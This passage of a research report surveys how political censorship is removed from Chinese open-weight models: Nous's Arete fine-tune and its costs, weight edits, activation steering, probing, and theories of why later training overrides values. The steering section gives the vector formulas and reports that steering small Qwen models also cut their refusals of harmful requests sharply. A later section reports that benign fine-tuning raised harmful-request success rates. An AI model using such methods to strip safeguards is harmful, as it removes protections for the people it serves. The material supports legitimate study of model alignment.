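To check Grok's grading, Nous graded 25 pilot prompts by hand and revised the grading instructions three times where its grades and Grok's disagreed. Twenty-five prompts is a small sample for a test of this size, though the required quotations at least make false positives easier to spot.

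### Retraining Qwen3.8 on another model's answers

Nous took its training answers from Inkling, an open-weight model made by the American company Thinking Machines Lab. *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that Nous wanted an open teacher model to avoid terms of use that restrict distillation. Nous considered Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra but rejected it because its record on China was uneven.

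The published dataset has 34,878 prompts on seven topics, and Nous accepted 29,236 of Inkling's answers for training. Nous removed every training prompt that overlapped with the test, so Arete could not have memorised the test answers. However, the test still mostly measures performance on the kinds of subject Nous trained for.

Nous then fine-tuned all of Qwen's language weights on the accepted answers in two passes. The run took 1,202 steps of 48 examples each and processed about 52.8 million tokens, or roughly 900 per example in each pass. Nous did not use preference optimisation, although the dataset would suit it because each of Inkling's answers is paired with one from Qwen.

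After training, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% (about 177 of the 803) to 0.9% (about 7). The average fact score rose from 2.32 to 2.98. The change was greatest on freedom of expression, where propaganda fell from 60% to 1% and the fact score rose from 0.89 to 2.44. Nous also tested models from other companies:

| Model | Developer | Average fact score (0–5) | Answers with propaganda |
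|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (the teacher) | Thinking Machines Lab | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 3.65 | 0.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 3.22 | 0.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu | 3.10 | 15% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 3.02 | 0.5% |
| **Arete-27B** | Nous Research | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 2.39 | 16% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | Alibaba | 2.32 | 22% |

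Nous ran Arete and Qwen3.8 at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, and the other models at 0.6, which allows some variation. At 0.6, Arete's fact score is 2.88 and Qwen's is 2.24, nearly the same gap as at temperature 0.

The fine-tuning changed the model's framing much more than its facts. Arete closed 97% of the gap between Qwen and Inkling on propaganda, but only 40% on facts. Some of the remaining gap probably has nothing to do with politics, because the fact score seems to depend partly on how much a model knows and how fully it answers. Google's Gemma shows almost no propaganda but scores lower on facts than Arete, while GLM scores higher than Arete despite giving propaganda in 15% of its answers. Still, 216 of Arete's answers scored 0 for facts, compared with 359 of Qwen's.

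Arete's general ability seems intact, though the evidence for this is thin. It scored 65.60% on Hermes Bench, compared with 65.77% for Qwen, and 70% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 67% for Qwen. Nous treats the first difference as noise and doesn't claim credit for the second. Serious damage would probably have lowered these scores, but a loss in a narrower skill might not have.

Nous trained and tested Arete only on English prompts, and Park notes that Nous has published no results in other languages. Chinese prompts can produce much more of the official line, as CAISI found with Kimi K2 Thinking, so Arete might do considerably worse in Chinese.

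### What the training run cost

At six operations per parameter per token, as before, Arete's run took

$$6 \times (27 \times 10^{9}) \times (52.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. The 52.8 million tokens already include both passes through the data (two passes over about 26.4 million), so the result doesn't need doubling. A modern data-centre GPU that sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in about 21,400 seconds, or six hours.

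The six-hour estimate is optimistic because real training runs are often much slower. The model card *qwen3.6 27b lora 1000ex numina666 tulu334* describes an unrelated adapter for a Qwen model of the same size. Training it on 529,693 tokens took 39 minutes on one Nvidia H100 GPU, or about 226 tokens per second. At that speed, Arete's 52.8 million tokens would take 65 hours. The adapter run processed one short example at a time, which wastes much of a GPU's capacity, so Arete's true figure is probably between 6 and 65 GPU-hours.

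Nous needed several GPUs at once because training Qwen takes more memory than the 80 GB on an H100. The weights alone take up about 54 GB. Training all of them also means storing the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which typically brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or some 430 GB. Splitting the work over eight GPUs shortens the training time but leaves the total number of GPU-hours about the same.

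Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the run would cost between $30 and $325. Even at three times that price, it would cost less than $1,000.

Nvidia pretrained a model about the size of Qwen3.8-27B on 25 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). If Alibaba used a similar amount for Qwen3.8-27B, Nous changed the model's political answers with about one token for every 470,000 used in pretraining.

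R1 1776 probably needed a similar amount of computation to Arete, even though R1 has 671 billion parameters, because it uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. If Perplexity's 40,000 examples averaged 1,500 tokens and the company trained on each one once, the run took about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations, roughly 50% more than Arete's.

The training run was probably a small part of what Nous spent. Before training, Inkling had to answer all the prompts. The answers Nous kept total at most 26.4 million tokens, which would cost about $130 at an assumed $5 per million. The rejected answers and any reasoning Inkling wrote before answering would add to that. Testing may have cost more, since Nous ran the 803 test prompts up to five times on each of nine models, which meant generating and grading around 40,000 answers. Nous may also have paid for earlier training runs that didn't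 work.

Staff time almost certainly cost more than all of this. People had to choose the subjects, find the sources, check the extracted facts and revise the grading instructions. If that took two or three people a month, their pay would have come to tens of thousands of dollars.

However, Nous has released the training prompts, both models' answers, the test and the grading scripts. Someone retraining another Chinese model in the same way could reuse them and pay for little more than the computing.

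Perplexity and Nous used far more examples to remove political values than researchers have needed to install them. Ten to 30 examples were enough to install censorship about Taiwan in the *R1dacted* experiment, while Perplexity used an average of about 130 per topic. This doesn't show that removal is harder, because the Taiwan model may have started closer to the intended behavior, and Perplexity wanted to cover 300 subjects in several languages. Both companies may also have used many more examples than they needed.

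### Removal without retraining on new answers

On 31 October 2026 Interpretic AI released a version of Qwen3.8-27B, the same model Nous started from. It made what it calls a "targeted weight edit" instead of retraining the model on another model's answers, as Nous did. The edit presumably changed selected weights directly. The company has published no paper or code, according to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), so outsiders can't work out what the edit cost.

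Interpretic tested the edit in Chinese, using the 145 political questions from Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and foreign models. For the 113 questions that are politically sensitive, a language model classified 98 of the original model's answers (86.7%) and 4 of the edited model's (3.5%) as censored.

These results suggest that removal can also work in Chinese, which Nous didn't test. But Interpretic doesn't name the model that did the judging or say whether a person checked any of its decisions. It also warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily a correct one. (Another company, Hirundo, reports a similar fall for a Qwen coding model that it trained to forget the behaviour.)

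A third approach, activation steering, leaves the model's weights unchanged. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to these numbers every time the model runs, which pushes the model towards or away from a behaviour. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), a paper from the Spanish AI company Multiverse Computing, used this method to reduce political refusals in Qwen models.

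To find the vector, they collected 5,209 prompts, 1,497 of them politically sensitive, and had the model answer each one five times. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to classify each answer as a refusal or not. They also counted deflections, omissions and state-aligned answers as refusals, because the model often produced official-sounding text instead of openly refusing.

In its simplest form, the vector for a layer is the difference between the average activations on refused prompts, $\mu_R$, and on answered prompts, $\mu_A$, scaled to length 1:

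$$v = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_A}{\lVert \mu_R - \mu_A \rVert}$$

The version that worked best gives more weight to clear refusals and clear answers. It also plays down directions in which the activations for answered prompts already vary a lot, since a difference there may have little to do with refusing. When the model runs, its activations $h$ in the chosen layers become

$$h' = h + \alpha s v$$

Here $s$ adjusts for the usual size of the activations in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from refusing. For an 80-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, the best setting was a weak push, $\alpha = -0.15$, across 16 layers.

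The researchers tested the method on 340 prompts about Chinese politics and on 100 harmful requests, such as help with fraud, which a model should nearly always refuse:

| Qwen model | Political refusals, before | After | Harmful requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.35% | 23.82% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 81.47% | 34.71% | 98% | 78% |
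| 4 billion parameters, standard chat | 89.12% | 32.65% | 99% | 55% |

In the large model, political refusals fell sharply, but the model did not become more willing to help with harmful requests. In the small models, refusals of harmful requests fell along with political refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that a small model represents all refusals in much the same way, so suppressing one kind also weakens the others. Someone removing the censorship from a small model would then also remove safeguards they might want to keep.

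The large model lost some general ability instead. Its score fell from 76.88% to 67.70% on a set of difficult engineering questions and from 72.95% to 69.54% on philosophy questions. Its scores in maths, programming, health and following instructions changed by less than two points. The engineering loss is larger than any that Perplexity or Nous reported, though they used different benchmarks.

Some of the remaining 23.82% of refusals may be appropriate, because some test prompts call for insurrection or other acts with severe legal consequences. The researchers considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% a reasonable target. The steered model fell below that range, so it may have answered some prompts that they thought it should refuse. Its refusal rate was also the lowest from the eight combinations of formula and training prompts that they tried on this model. The others left refusal rates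 of between 27% and 67%, so someone who uses the same general method may not get a rate as low as 23.82%.

Steering avoids a training run, but finding the vector for the large model required generating and judging about 26,000 answers. Whoever runs the model has to apply the vector every time, because an ordinary copy of the weights doesn't include it. Steering can only bring out what a model has already learned. García-Ferrero and colleagues did not test whether the new answers were factually correct.

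Someone with the weights can also use this method to increase political refusals, about as easily as to reduce them. With a positive $\alpha$, the same vector raised the large model's refusal rate on questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on other prompts. Stronger steering raised it to 72% but made the model refuse somewhat more of the other prompts. Trying to reach 100% made the model refuse almost everything.

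### A small adapter that worked on one Qwen and not the next

The smallest attempt on Qwen3.8 mostly failed. The hobbyist who had trained an adapter for Qwen3.6 on 492 preference pairs used the same pairs to train one for Qwen3.8-27B. On a 29-item test, the adapted Qwen3.6 passed 28 items, while Qwen3.8 passed 17 before training and 19 afterwards. Qwen3.8 also scored 19 with the old Qwen3.6 adapter loaded onto it without further training.

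Eighteen of the 29 items check political facts, and the standard is low. An answer passes if it contains at least one required fact and none of a set of whitewashing phrases. The adapted Qwen3.6 passed all 18, while Qwen3.8 went from passing 10 to passing 12.

Even before training, Qwen3.8 passed items on the Xinjiang camps, the 1959 uprising in Tibet, Liu Xiaobo and the status of Taiwan. But it failed ten items every time, both before and after training. Six were about Tiananmen and a seventh was about Zhao Ziyang, the party leader who lost his post in 1989 after opposing the crackdown. Training did not change the wording of the model's refusal, a stock warning about false and possibly illegal information.

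The wording of the questions also mattered. Qwen3.8 passed a leading question but failed a neutral one on both Xinjiang and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Sanchez found the opposite in an older Qwen base model, which did best on neutral items. The hobbyist thinks Qwen3.8 is matching particular phrases and that its suppression of these subjects is hard to train away.

The test can't show that training had no effect, because it had few items and always used the model's most probable next token. Training could have made the refusals much less likely without changing the result, as long as they remained the most probable response. The hobbyist also tried only one dataset and one group of settings, and accepts that more data or a larger adapter might work.

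Nous's results on the same model suggest that a larger effort does work. Nous used about 60 times as many examples, trained all the language weights instead of an adapter, and used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. Any of these differences could explain why it succeeded. Its scores cover broad themes, though, so they don't show how much of the Tiananmen censorship it removed.

Still, one dataset was enough to remove political values from Qwen3.6 but not from Qwen3.8. This is some evidence that removal became more expensive between the two versions, whether or not Alibaba intended it. If Nous's much larger training run was enough, the computing cost rose from that of a very small run to a few hundred dollars at most.

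### Who measured the results

Most of these measurements come from the companies that made the modified models. Perplexity tested R1 1776, Nous tested Arete and Interpretic tested its own edit. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication of Interpretic's or Hirundo's figures. A company that offers a corrected model benefits when the original looks bad and its version looks good, and it chooses the test questions, the judge and the definition of censorship.

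Those choices can change the numbers a lot. Three of these projects started from Qwen3.8-27B. Before modification, it gave propaganda in 22% of its answers on Nous's test, gave censored answers to 87% of Interpretic's sensitive questions, and failed 8 of the hobbyist's 18 political items (44%). The testers counted different things and used different questions and languages, so all three figures could be accurate, but they can't be used to rank the methods. Nobody knows whether Interpretic's fall from 87% to 3.5% represents more or less removal than Nous's fall from 22% to 0.9%.

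The direction of the results is more credible than their size. Perplexity, Nous, Interpretic, and García-Ferrero and colleagues all found large falls using different methods and tests. The hobbyist, who had no product to sell, is the main exception.

Nous Research has published every prompt, the required facts, the judge's instructions and the grading scripts, so outsiders can check its figures. They can also download and test R1 1776 and Interpretic's model, but they can't exactly repeat Perplexity's removal without its training answers, or Interpretic's without its code.

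## Why later training overrides these values so easily

Arete removed nearly all the propaganda from a model's answers by training it on about 53 million tokens, although Alibaba had probably trained the model on trillions. One explanation is that post-training changes how a model expresses what it has learned but leaves the knowledge in place, so later training has little knowledge to add. Another is elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to move back towards its pretraining behaviour during further training.

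If post-training only changes what a model expresses, any value it installs should be fairly easy to replace. If elasticity is the main cause, a value should be easy to remove when it contradicts the pretraining text and hard to remove when it agrees with that text.

### Detecting a topic and choosing a response

Frank divides a model's handling of a sensitive prompt into three stages. The model detects that the topic is sensitive. It then routes the prompt to a policy, such as refusing, repeating an official account or answering factually. Finally, it generates text that fits the policy. In this account, post-training mostly changes the routing. The stages describe behaviour, and Frank did not find three separate parts of the network.

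To test for detection, Frank trained linear probes on nine open-weight models from five developers. A linear probe is a classifier that adds up a model's activations, each multiplied by a learned weight, and checks whether the total passes a threshold. In all nine models, the probes distinguished 24 prompts on subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet from 24 matched prompts on other subjects without error.

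Frank points out that this result means very little. A layer of Qwen3-8B produces 4,096 activations, so with only 48 prompts a probe can find weights that separate almost any two groups. Probes also perfectly separated prompts about food from prompts about technology, and they separated groups that Frank had labelled at random.

A harder test trained each probe on five of the six sensitive subjects and tested it on the sixth. The best layer's accuracy ranged from 94% to 100% across eight models, whereas probes trained on random labels did no better than chance in a similar test. The models therefore seem to represent political sensitivity in general, as well as the individual subjects. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, so a model can represent political sensitivity without any training in Chinese censorship.

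Models with similar detection scores gave very different answers. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. They found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 78% of those from a small DeepSeek model. They rated 88% of GLM-4-9B's answers as accurate and found no propaganda in them, while Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions.

The best evidence that the facts survive comes from GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model. It gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 English prompts about sensitive subjects, including Tiananmen. When Frank asked in Chinese, it refused to answer questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The weights were the same both times, so they must contain the facts, at least in a form that English prompts can bring out.

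Frank's account also fits the shift from refusals to narrative steering across Qwen generations. Probes did about equally well on the older and newer models, which suggests that Alibaba changed how the models respond but left detection alone. Someone who removed only the refusals from an older Qwen model might accidentally make a similar change and get fluent answers that repeat the official line.

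### Removing the political direction

If routing depends on a detectable signal, deleting the signal should change the answers. Frank tried this on four models. At a given layer, Frank computed a political direction $\hat{v}$ from the sensitive and matched prompts, in the same way as the simplest steering vector of García-Ferrero and colleagues. The edit to the activations $h$ is

$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot \hat{v})\hat{v}$$

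The dot product $h \cdot \hat{v}$ measures how far the activations $h$ point in the political direction $\hat{v}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes all of that component and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged, as projecting out a direction normally does. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{v} = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$.

However, Frank tested strengths from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. With $\alpha = 8$, the same example gives $(-21, 4)$. As written, the formula reverses the signal and makes it seven times as large, which is a much more drastic change than deleting it.

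According to Frank, three of the four models gave accurate answers after the edit: GLM-4-9B, the small DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini. But they often gave accurate answers before it, too. Human reviewers classified 32 answers from these models under each condition:

| Type of answer | No edit | Political direction edited | Safety direction edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
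| Evasive, in line with the party | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented or off-topic | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The safety direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Editing it produced 25 answers that were at least partly factual, compared with 24 for the political direction and 20 for no edit. With so few answers, none of these differences is convincing. The results also pool two Chinese models with Phi-4-mini, which had little Chinese censorship to remove. The results show that editing didn't destroy the models' factual knowledge, but they are only weak evidence that it led the models to state facts they had withheld.

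Qwen3-8B responded differently. It stopped refusing, but only 1% of its 96 answers were accurate. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the party in the 1950s. Frank says 72% of the answers contained a wrong event or date. In the detailed results, those categories make up 39% and 20%, or 59% together. The 72% seems to include another 14% that merely lost the topic, allowing for rounding.

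Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores political sensitivity and factual knowledge together, so an edit that removes one also removes the other. The strength of the edit could also explain the loss of knowledge. The 96 answers came from edits at a range of strengths, some of which made the text less coherent, and reviewers classed 19% of the answers as garbled.

Editing the safety direction in Qwen3-8B produced no wrong events, which favours Frank's explanation. But the same $\alpha$ can cause a much larger disturbance along one direction than along another, because its effect also depends on $h \cdot \hat{v}$. Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 models sometimes answer censored questions correctly, so the failure probably reflects the edit more than what the model has learned.

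Editing a direction also has narrow effects. A direction that Frank computed from Tiananmen prompts removed the refusals about Tiananmen, but one computed from eight subjects only reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Applying Qwen's direction to GLM-4-9B only reduced refusals from five to four out of 48. Someone using this method would have to find a new direction for each model and perhaps for each subject.

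Frank repeated the Tiananmen experiment with separate prompts for choosing the edit's strength and for testing it, because the original experiment had used some prompts for both. The repeat doesn't show whether the original result holds without that overlap, because the unedited model refused none of the test prompts, so there were no refusals for the edit to remove.

### Routing without a single switch

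The follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), looked for the parts of the network that turn detection into refusal. It focused on attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

Refusal seems to start with one attention head in layer 17. It attends to the sensitive word in a prompt, and several heads in later layers then strengthen the refusal signal. Disabling the layer-17 head weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

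To measure the head's importance, Frank replaced its activations on a sensitive prompt with those from a matching harmless one. This closed only 1.1% of the gap between the two prompts, measured by the probability the model assigned to an ordinary answer, though the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Disabling heads had little effect on the text the models produced. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the equivalent head left all 30 refusals in place, and intervening on 26 heads left 18. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, disabling a group of heads changed one refusal out of 30. Refusal appears to be spread over many components, so removing one or two is not enough. Fine-tuning may work better because it adjusts many components at once, although Frank did not compare the two methods.

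### Partisan knowledge in a neutral model

There is also evidence of surviving knowledge outside Chinese models. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on American party politics. Tam used a probe trained on the chat model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one tweet from each party, it would score the Republican tweet higher about 93% of the time.

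The probe's weights define a partisan direction, where higher scores are more Republican. Tam gave the base and chat models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured where their activations fell along this direction. The base model's scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25 and the chat model's from −0.01 to 0.39, a range less than a quarter as wide.

The two models' text differed in the same way. The base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's voice, while the chat model described the Foundation and listed its positions. Both gave similar advice when the opening was about cooking a steak.

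Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Five features corresponded to recognisable party arguments, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of these were active in the base model on a few prompts, but none was active in the chat model on any of the 84 prompts.

When Tam strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

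The probe found partisanship in the chat model, which is good evidence that the model still represents it. In earlier experiments that Tam describes, pushing the chat model along the whole partisan direction also produced partisan text, though sometimes for the wrong side. The evidence that this structure survived from the base model is weaker, because Tam did not train a probe on the base model and warns against reading its scores as strictly partisan.

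One of Tam's supporting tests strengthens a feature by adding a fixed vector to the activations, so the partisan score has to shift by a fixed amount in any model. Tam nevertheless takes the equal shifts in the two models as a sign that the chat model's internal representation still responds.

Tam also did not retrain the chat model, so the study doesn't show how many examples would bring the partisan text back. The chat model stayed neutral under the smaller attempts to shift it. Knowledge that survives in a model makes it easier to teach the model different answers, but doesn't explain why later training overrides the existing ones.

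### Elasticity as a theory of compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024; later revised) argues that a model retains what it learned from a large dataset but easily loses what it learned from a small one.

They treat training as compression. If a model gives the next token a probability $p$, an efficient code can store that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text.

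Suppose that $D_1$ is the pretraining data, $D_2$ is the much smaller set of examples that installed a value, and $D_3$ is a still smaller set that someone uses to retrain the model. Ji and colleagues assume that the finished model reflects all three in proportion to their sizes:

$$p = \frac{|D_1|p_1 + |D_2|p_2 + |D_3|p_3}{|D_1| + |D_2| + |D_3|}$$

They then ask how well the model compresses the first two datasets as $D_3$ grows. Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$. Their theorem is that

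$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides are proportional, apart from a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, a little new training changes the model's fit to the fine-tuning data roughly 1,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues infer that later training disrupts the installed behaviour long before it disrupts what the model learned in pretraining.

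The signs don't support that inference, though. In the theorem, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ both rise as $D_3$ grows, and the text treats a rise as worse compression. But the proof defines $\gamma$ as the number of bits used by a code chosen without knowledge of the data, minus the number used by the model. This is the number of bits saved, so a rise should mean better compression.

Reversing the definition does not solve the problem, because the two quantities cannot both rise. Under the paper's own assumptions, when $D_3$ is very small,

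$$k\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} + \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = 0$$

The proof omits this because it drops a term for $D_1$ that is as large as the result. With the term restored, the change for $D_2$ is still $k$ times the change for $D_1$, but in the opposite direction. The model compresses the pretraining data $D_1$ slightly worse and the fine-tuning data $D_2$ slightly better, because new data dilutes the influence of $D_1$, which is unrelated to $D_2$.

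The theorem also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. It treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference. Because of these weaknesses, the evidence for elasticity has to come from experiments.

### Experiments on elasticity

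Ji and colleagues first tested whether moving a model back towards an earlier stage of fine-tuning is easier than moving it forward to a later one. They fine-tuned two Llama 2 models and one Llama 3 model, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and saved a copy of each at three stages. They collected answers from each copy, trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and vice versa, and compared the training losses, which are lower when a model fits its new examples better.

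Going back produced the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but some of the differences were tiny. The losses were 0.2320 and 0.2327 for one pair of safety-trained models, and 0.1719 and 0.1721 for a pair trained on truthfulness. The largest gap was between 0.2268 and 0.3229. The paper reports no repeat runs for these losses, so the smallest gaps could be noise, but noise alone is unlikely to favor going back all 27 times.

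A more serious problem is that the two directions used different target answers. If earlier copies write simpler or more predictable answers, any model will fit them more easily, whether or not it tends to return to its earlier state. The experiment also compares only stages of fine-tuning, and never returns a model all the way to its base version.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers tested for rebound by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in another.

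Models given more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster once negative training began. The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast fall as a return towards pretraining behaviour and the slower phase as resistance to moving beyond it. They found the same pattern with DPO and in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among smaller Qwen models, the initial fall was faster as model size increased. It was also faster in versions of a small Llama-style model that had received more pretraining.

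These results are consistent with elasticity, but other explanations fit them too. A model that scores close to the maximum has further to fall, and most training produces its largest changes early on. The same rebound also appeared when the researchers trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. Pretraining could have left the model somewhere in the middle, where it returned from both sides, but it is equally possible that the later examples overrode the earlier ones each time.

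Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide the best separate evidence in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples, chosen in three ways from a set of about 15,000. One selection contained the examples with the largest gradients, which call for the biggest changes to the weights, another contained examples with moderate gradients, and the third was random.

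The researchers then measured how far each model's output probabilities were from those of its pretrained version and its original chat version. A smaller number means that the two are more alike:

| Model | Examples used | Distance from pretrained version | Distance from chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
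| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on large-gradient examples moved both models furthest from their chat versions and left them closest to their pretrained versions. It also weakened their safeguards most, even though none of the examples was about safety. The share of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on large-gradient examples, but only to 5.8% after training on moderate-gradient ones.

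Part of the explanation may be answer length. Bach and colleagues found that the large-gradient examples mostly asked for short answers, whereas chat models tend to write long ones. Training on these examples may have undone that habit and disturbed the safeguards along with it. The link between individual gradients and the direction back to the pretrained weights was modest, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers.

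These experiments covered film reviews, safety, truthfulness and general instructions, mostly on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. None tested political values, so applying elasticity to answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen is an extrapolation.

### Which values pretraining would protect

If the extrapolation holds, it should be much easier to train a model toward the views in its pretraining text than away from them. Most English text about Tiananmen that mentions the army's actions probably says that soldiers killed protesters. A model that denies this in English contradicts its pretraining text, so further training should weaken the denial fairly easily. Chinese text that has passed through state censorship is closer to the official account, so the same denial may be harder to remove in Chinese.

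National favouritism should behave differently, because most base models are close to neutral between countries. Further training should weaken a Chinese model's preference for China and a French model's preference for France. An attitude found in most of the pretraining text should be harder to remove, whichever government favours it.

Some of the existing evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that ordinary retraining pulls models back towards pretraining. Colville and colleagues, and Ito and Takaguchi, found that official positions survived in Chinese models that other companies had adapted for their own purposes. If the idea were right, those models should have lost much of their official slant. The companies may have trained them too little, or the pretraining text may also have leaned that way.

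Installing censorship should also meet resistance when it contradicts pretraining. *R1dacted* found very little resistance when using ten examples about Taiwan, though its Qwen model may already have leaned towards the official account.

### When the last trainer wins

A simpler explanation is that the most recent training usually prevails, whichever direction it pushes the model. Chen and colleagues moved models both left and right, and some of the largest shifts went against the model's original leaning. García-Ferrero and colleagues used the same vector to raise and to lower political refusals. Neither result has to be explained by a pull towards what the model learned in pretraining.

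A recent theory points the same way. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how a small amount of supervised fine-tuning changes the probability $S$ that a model's answer shows a chosen trait. In a simplified version for a single token, the change is proportional to

$$S(1-S)\left[\sum_i (q^+_i - q^-_i)p_i - S\sum_i (q^+_i)^2 + (1-S)\sum_i (q^-_i)^2\right]$$

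Here $q^+$ gives the model's token probabilities in answers that show the trait, $q^-$ gives them in answers that don't, and $p$ gives the token probabilities in the new training data. The first sum is positive if the new data looks more like answers that show the trait than answers that don't. The other two terms, which Huang and colleagues call the rebound force, push against whatever the model already tends to write.

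Pretraining enters the formula only through the model's current probabilities, and the formula works the same way whether the trait is censorship or candour. A heavily censored model should rebound towards candour when someone trains it on candid answers, and the reverse should hold for a very candid model trained on official answers.

The sums of squares measure how concentrated the answers are. If a model shows the trait 90% of the time and always starts those answers with the same token, the second term is −0.9. If those answers start with ten different tokens equally often, the term is only −0.09. Other things being equal, later training should therefore override a stock refusal faster than a varied set of official answers.

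That seems to conflict with the failed Qwen3.8 adapter, which left the model's stock refusals about Tiananmen unchanged. The factor $S(1-S)$ may explain the failure. The factor is 0.09 when a model refuses 90% of the time but about 0.001 when it refuses 99.9% of the time, so training barely changes an almost certain refusal at first. The hobbyist's small training run may have stopped too early to show any effect.

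Later training doesn't completely erase the effects of earlier training. Huang and colleagues predict that a trait can be trained in faster the second time, even after other training has made it hard to see. They report this effect for safety, for film-review sentiment and for models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. If it also applies to politics, a developer could restore official answers to a model after their removal with fewer examples than it took to instill them. The ten examples about Taiwan may have worked for the same reason.

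The theory assumes small updates and that the influence of one example on another stays fairly stable during training. It also doesn't predict what happens when the last trainer uses material that has little to do with the value. For instance, Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference optimisation left most values from fine-tuning in place. The last trainer therefore has a large advantage only when the new examples bear on the value.

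A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish this explanation from elasticity. Researchers could take two copies of a base model, train one on a claim that its pretraining text supports and the other on the opposite claim, and continue until both copies hold their claims equally strongly. They would then train each copy on the same number of examples of the other copy's claim. If elasticity is the cause, the claim that contradicts the pretraining text should disappear much sooner. If later training simply overrides earlier training, both claims should disappear at about the same rate.

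### Decisions that seem to resist retraining

The main evidence that earlier training can be hard to override comes from *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026), a study by eBay researchers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B chat models to decide whether a platform should remove or allow health claims and offensive posts. They then tried to make each model more permissive or stricter, first with written instructions and then by fine-tuning an adapter on up to 1,500 examples.

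The study counts a success when a model changes an original decision that conflicts with the new policy. Written instructions succeeded in 10% to 80% of cases. Fine-tuning succeeded in 12% to 64%, and in six of eight tests it changed fewer decisions than instructions alone.

Much of this apparently strong evidence against the last trainer's advantage comes from how Barreto and colleagues count conflicts. When testing a stricter policy, they treat every item that the model originally allowed as a conflict. But under their own training labels, the model should still allow posts that are neither hateful nor offensive, so they count a model that correctly allows those posts as having resisted.

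The measured success rate is much lower when it includes posts that the policy did not require the model to remove. In Llama's test of the stricter policy on offensive posts, fine-tuning changed 27 of 127 decisions, a success rate of 21%. The published breakdown implies that 99 of those posts were neither hateful nor offensive. Of the 28 that the policy did require the model to remove, fine-tuning changed the decision on 22, or 79%.

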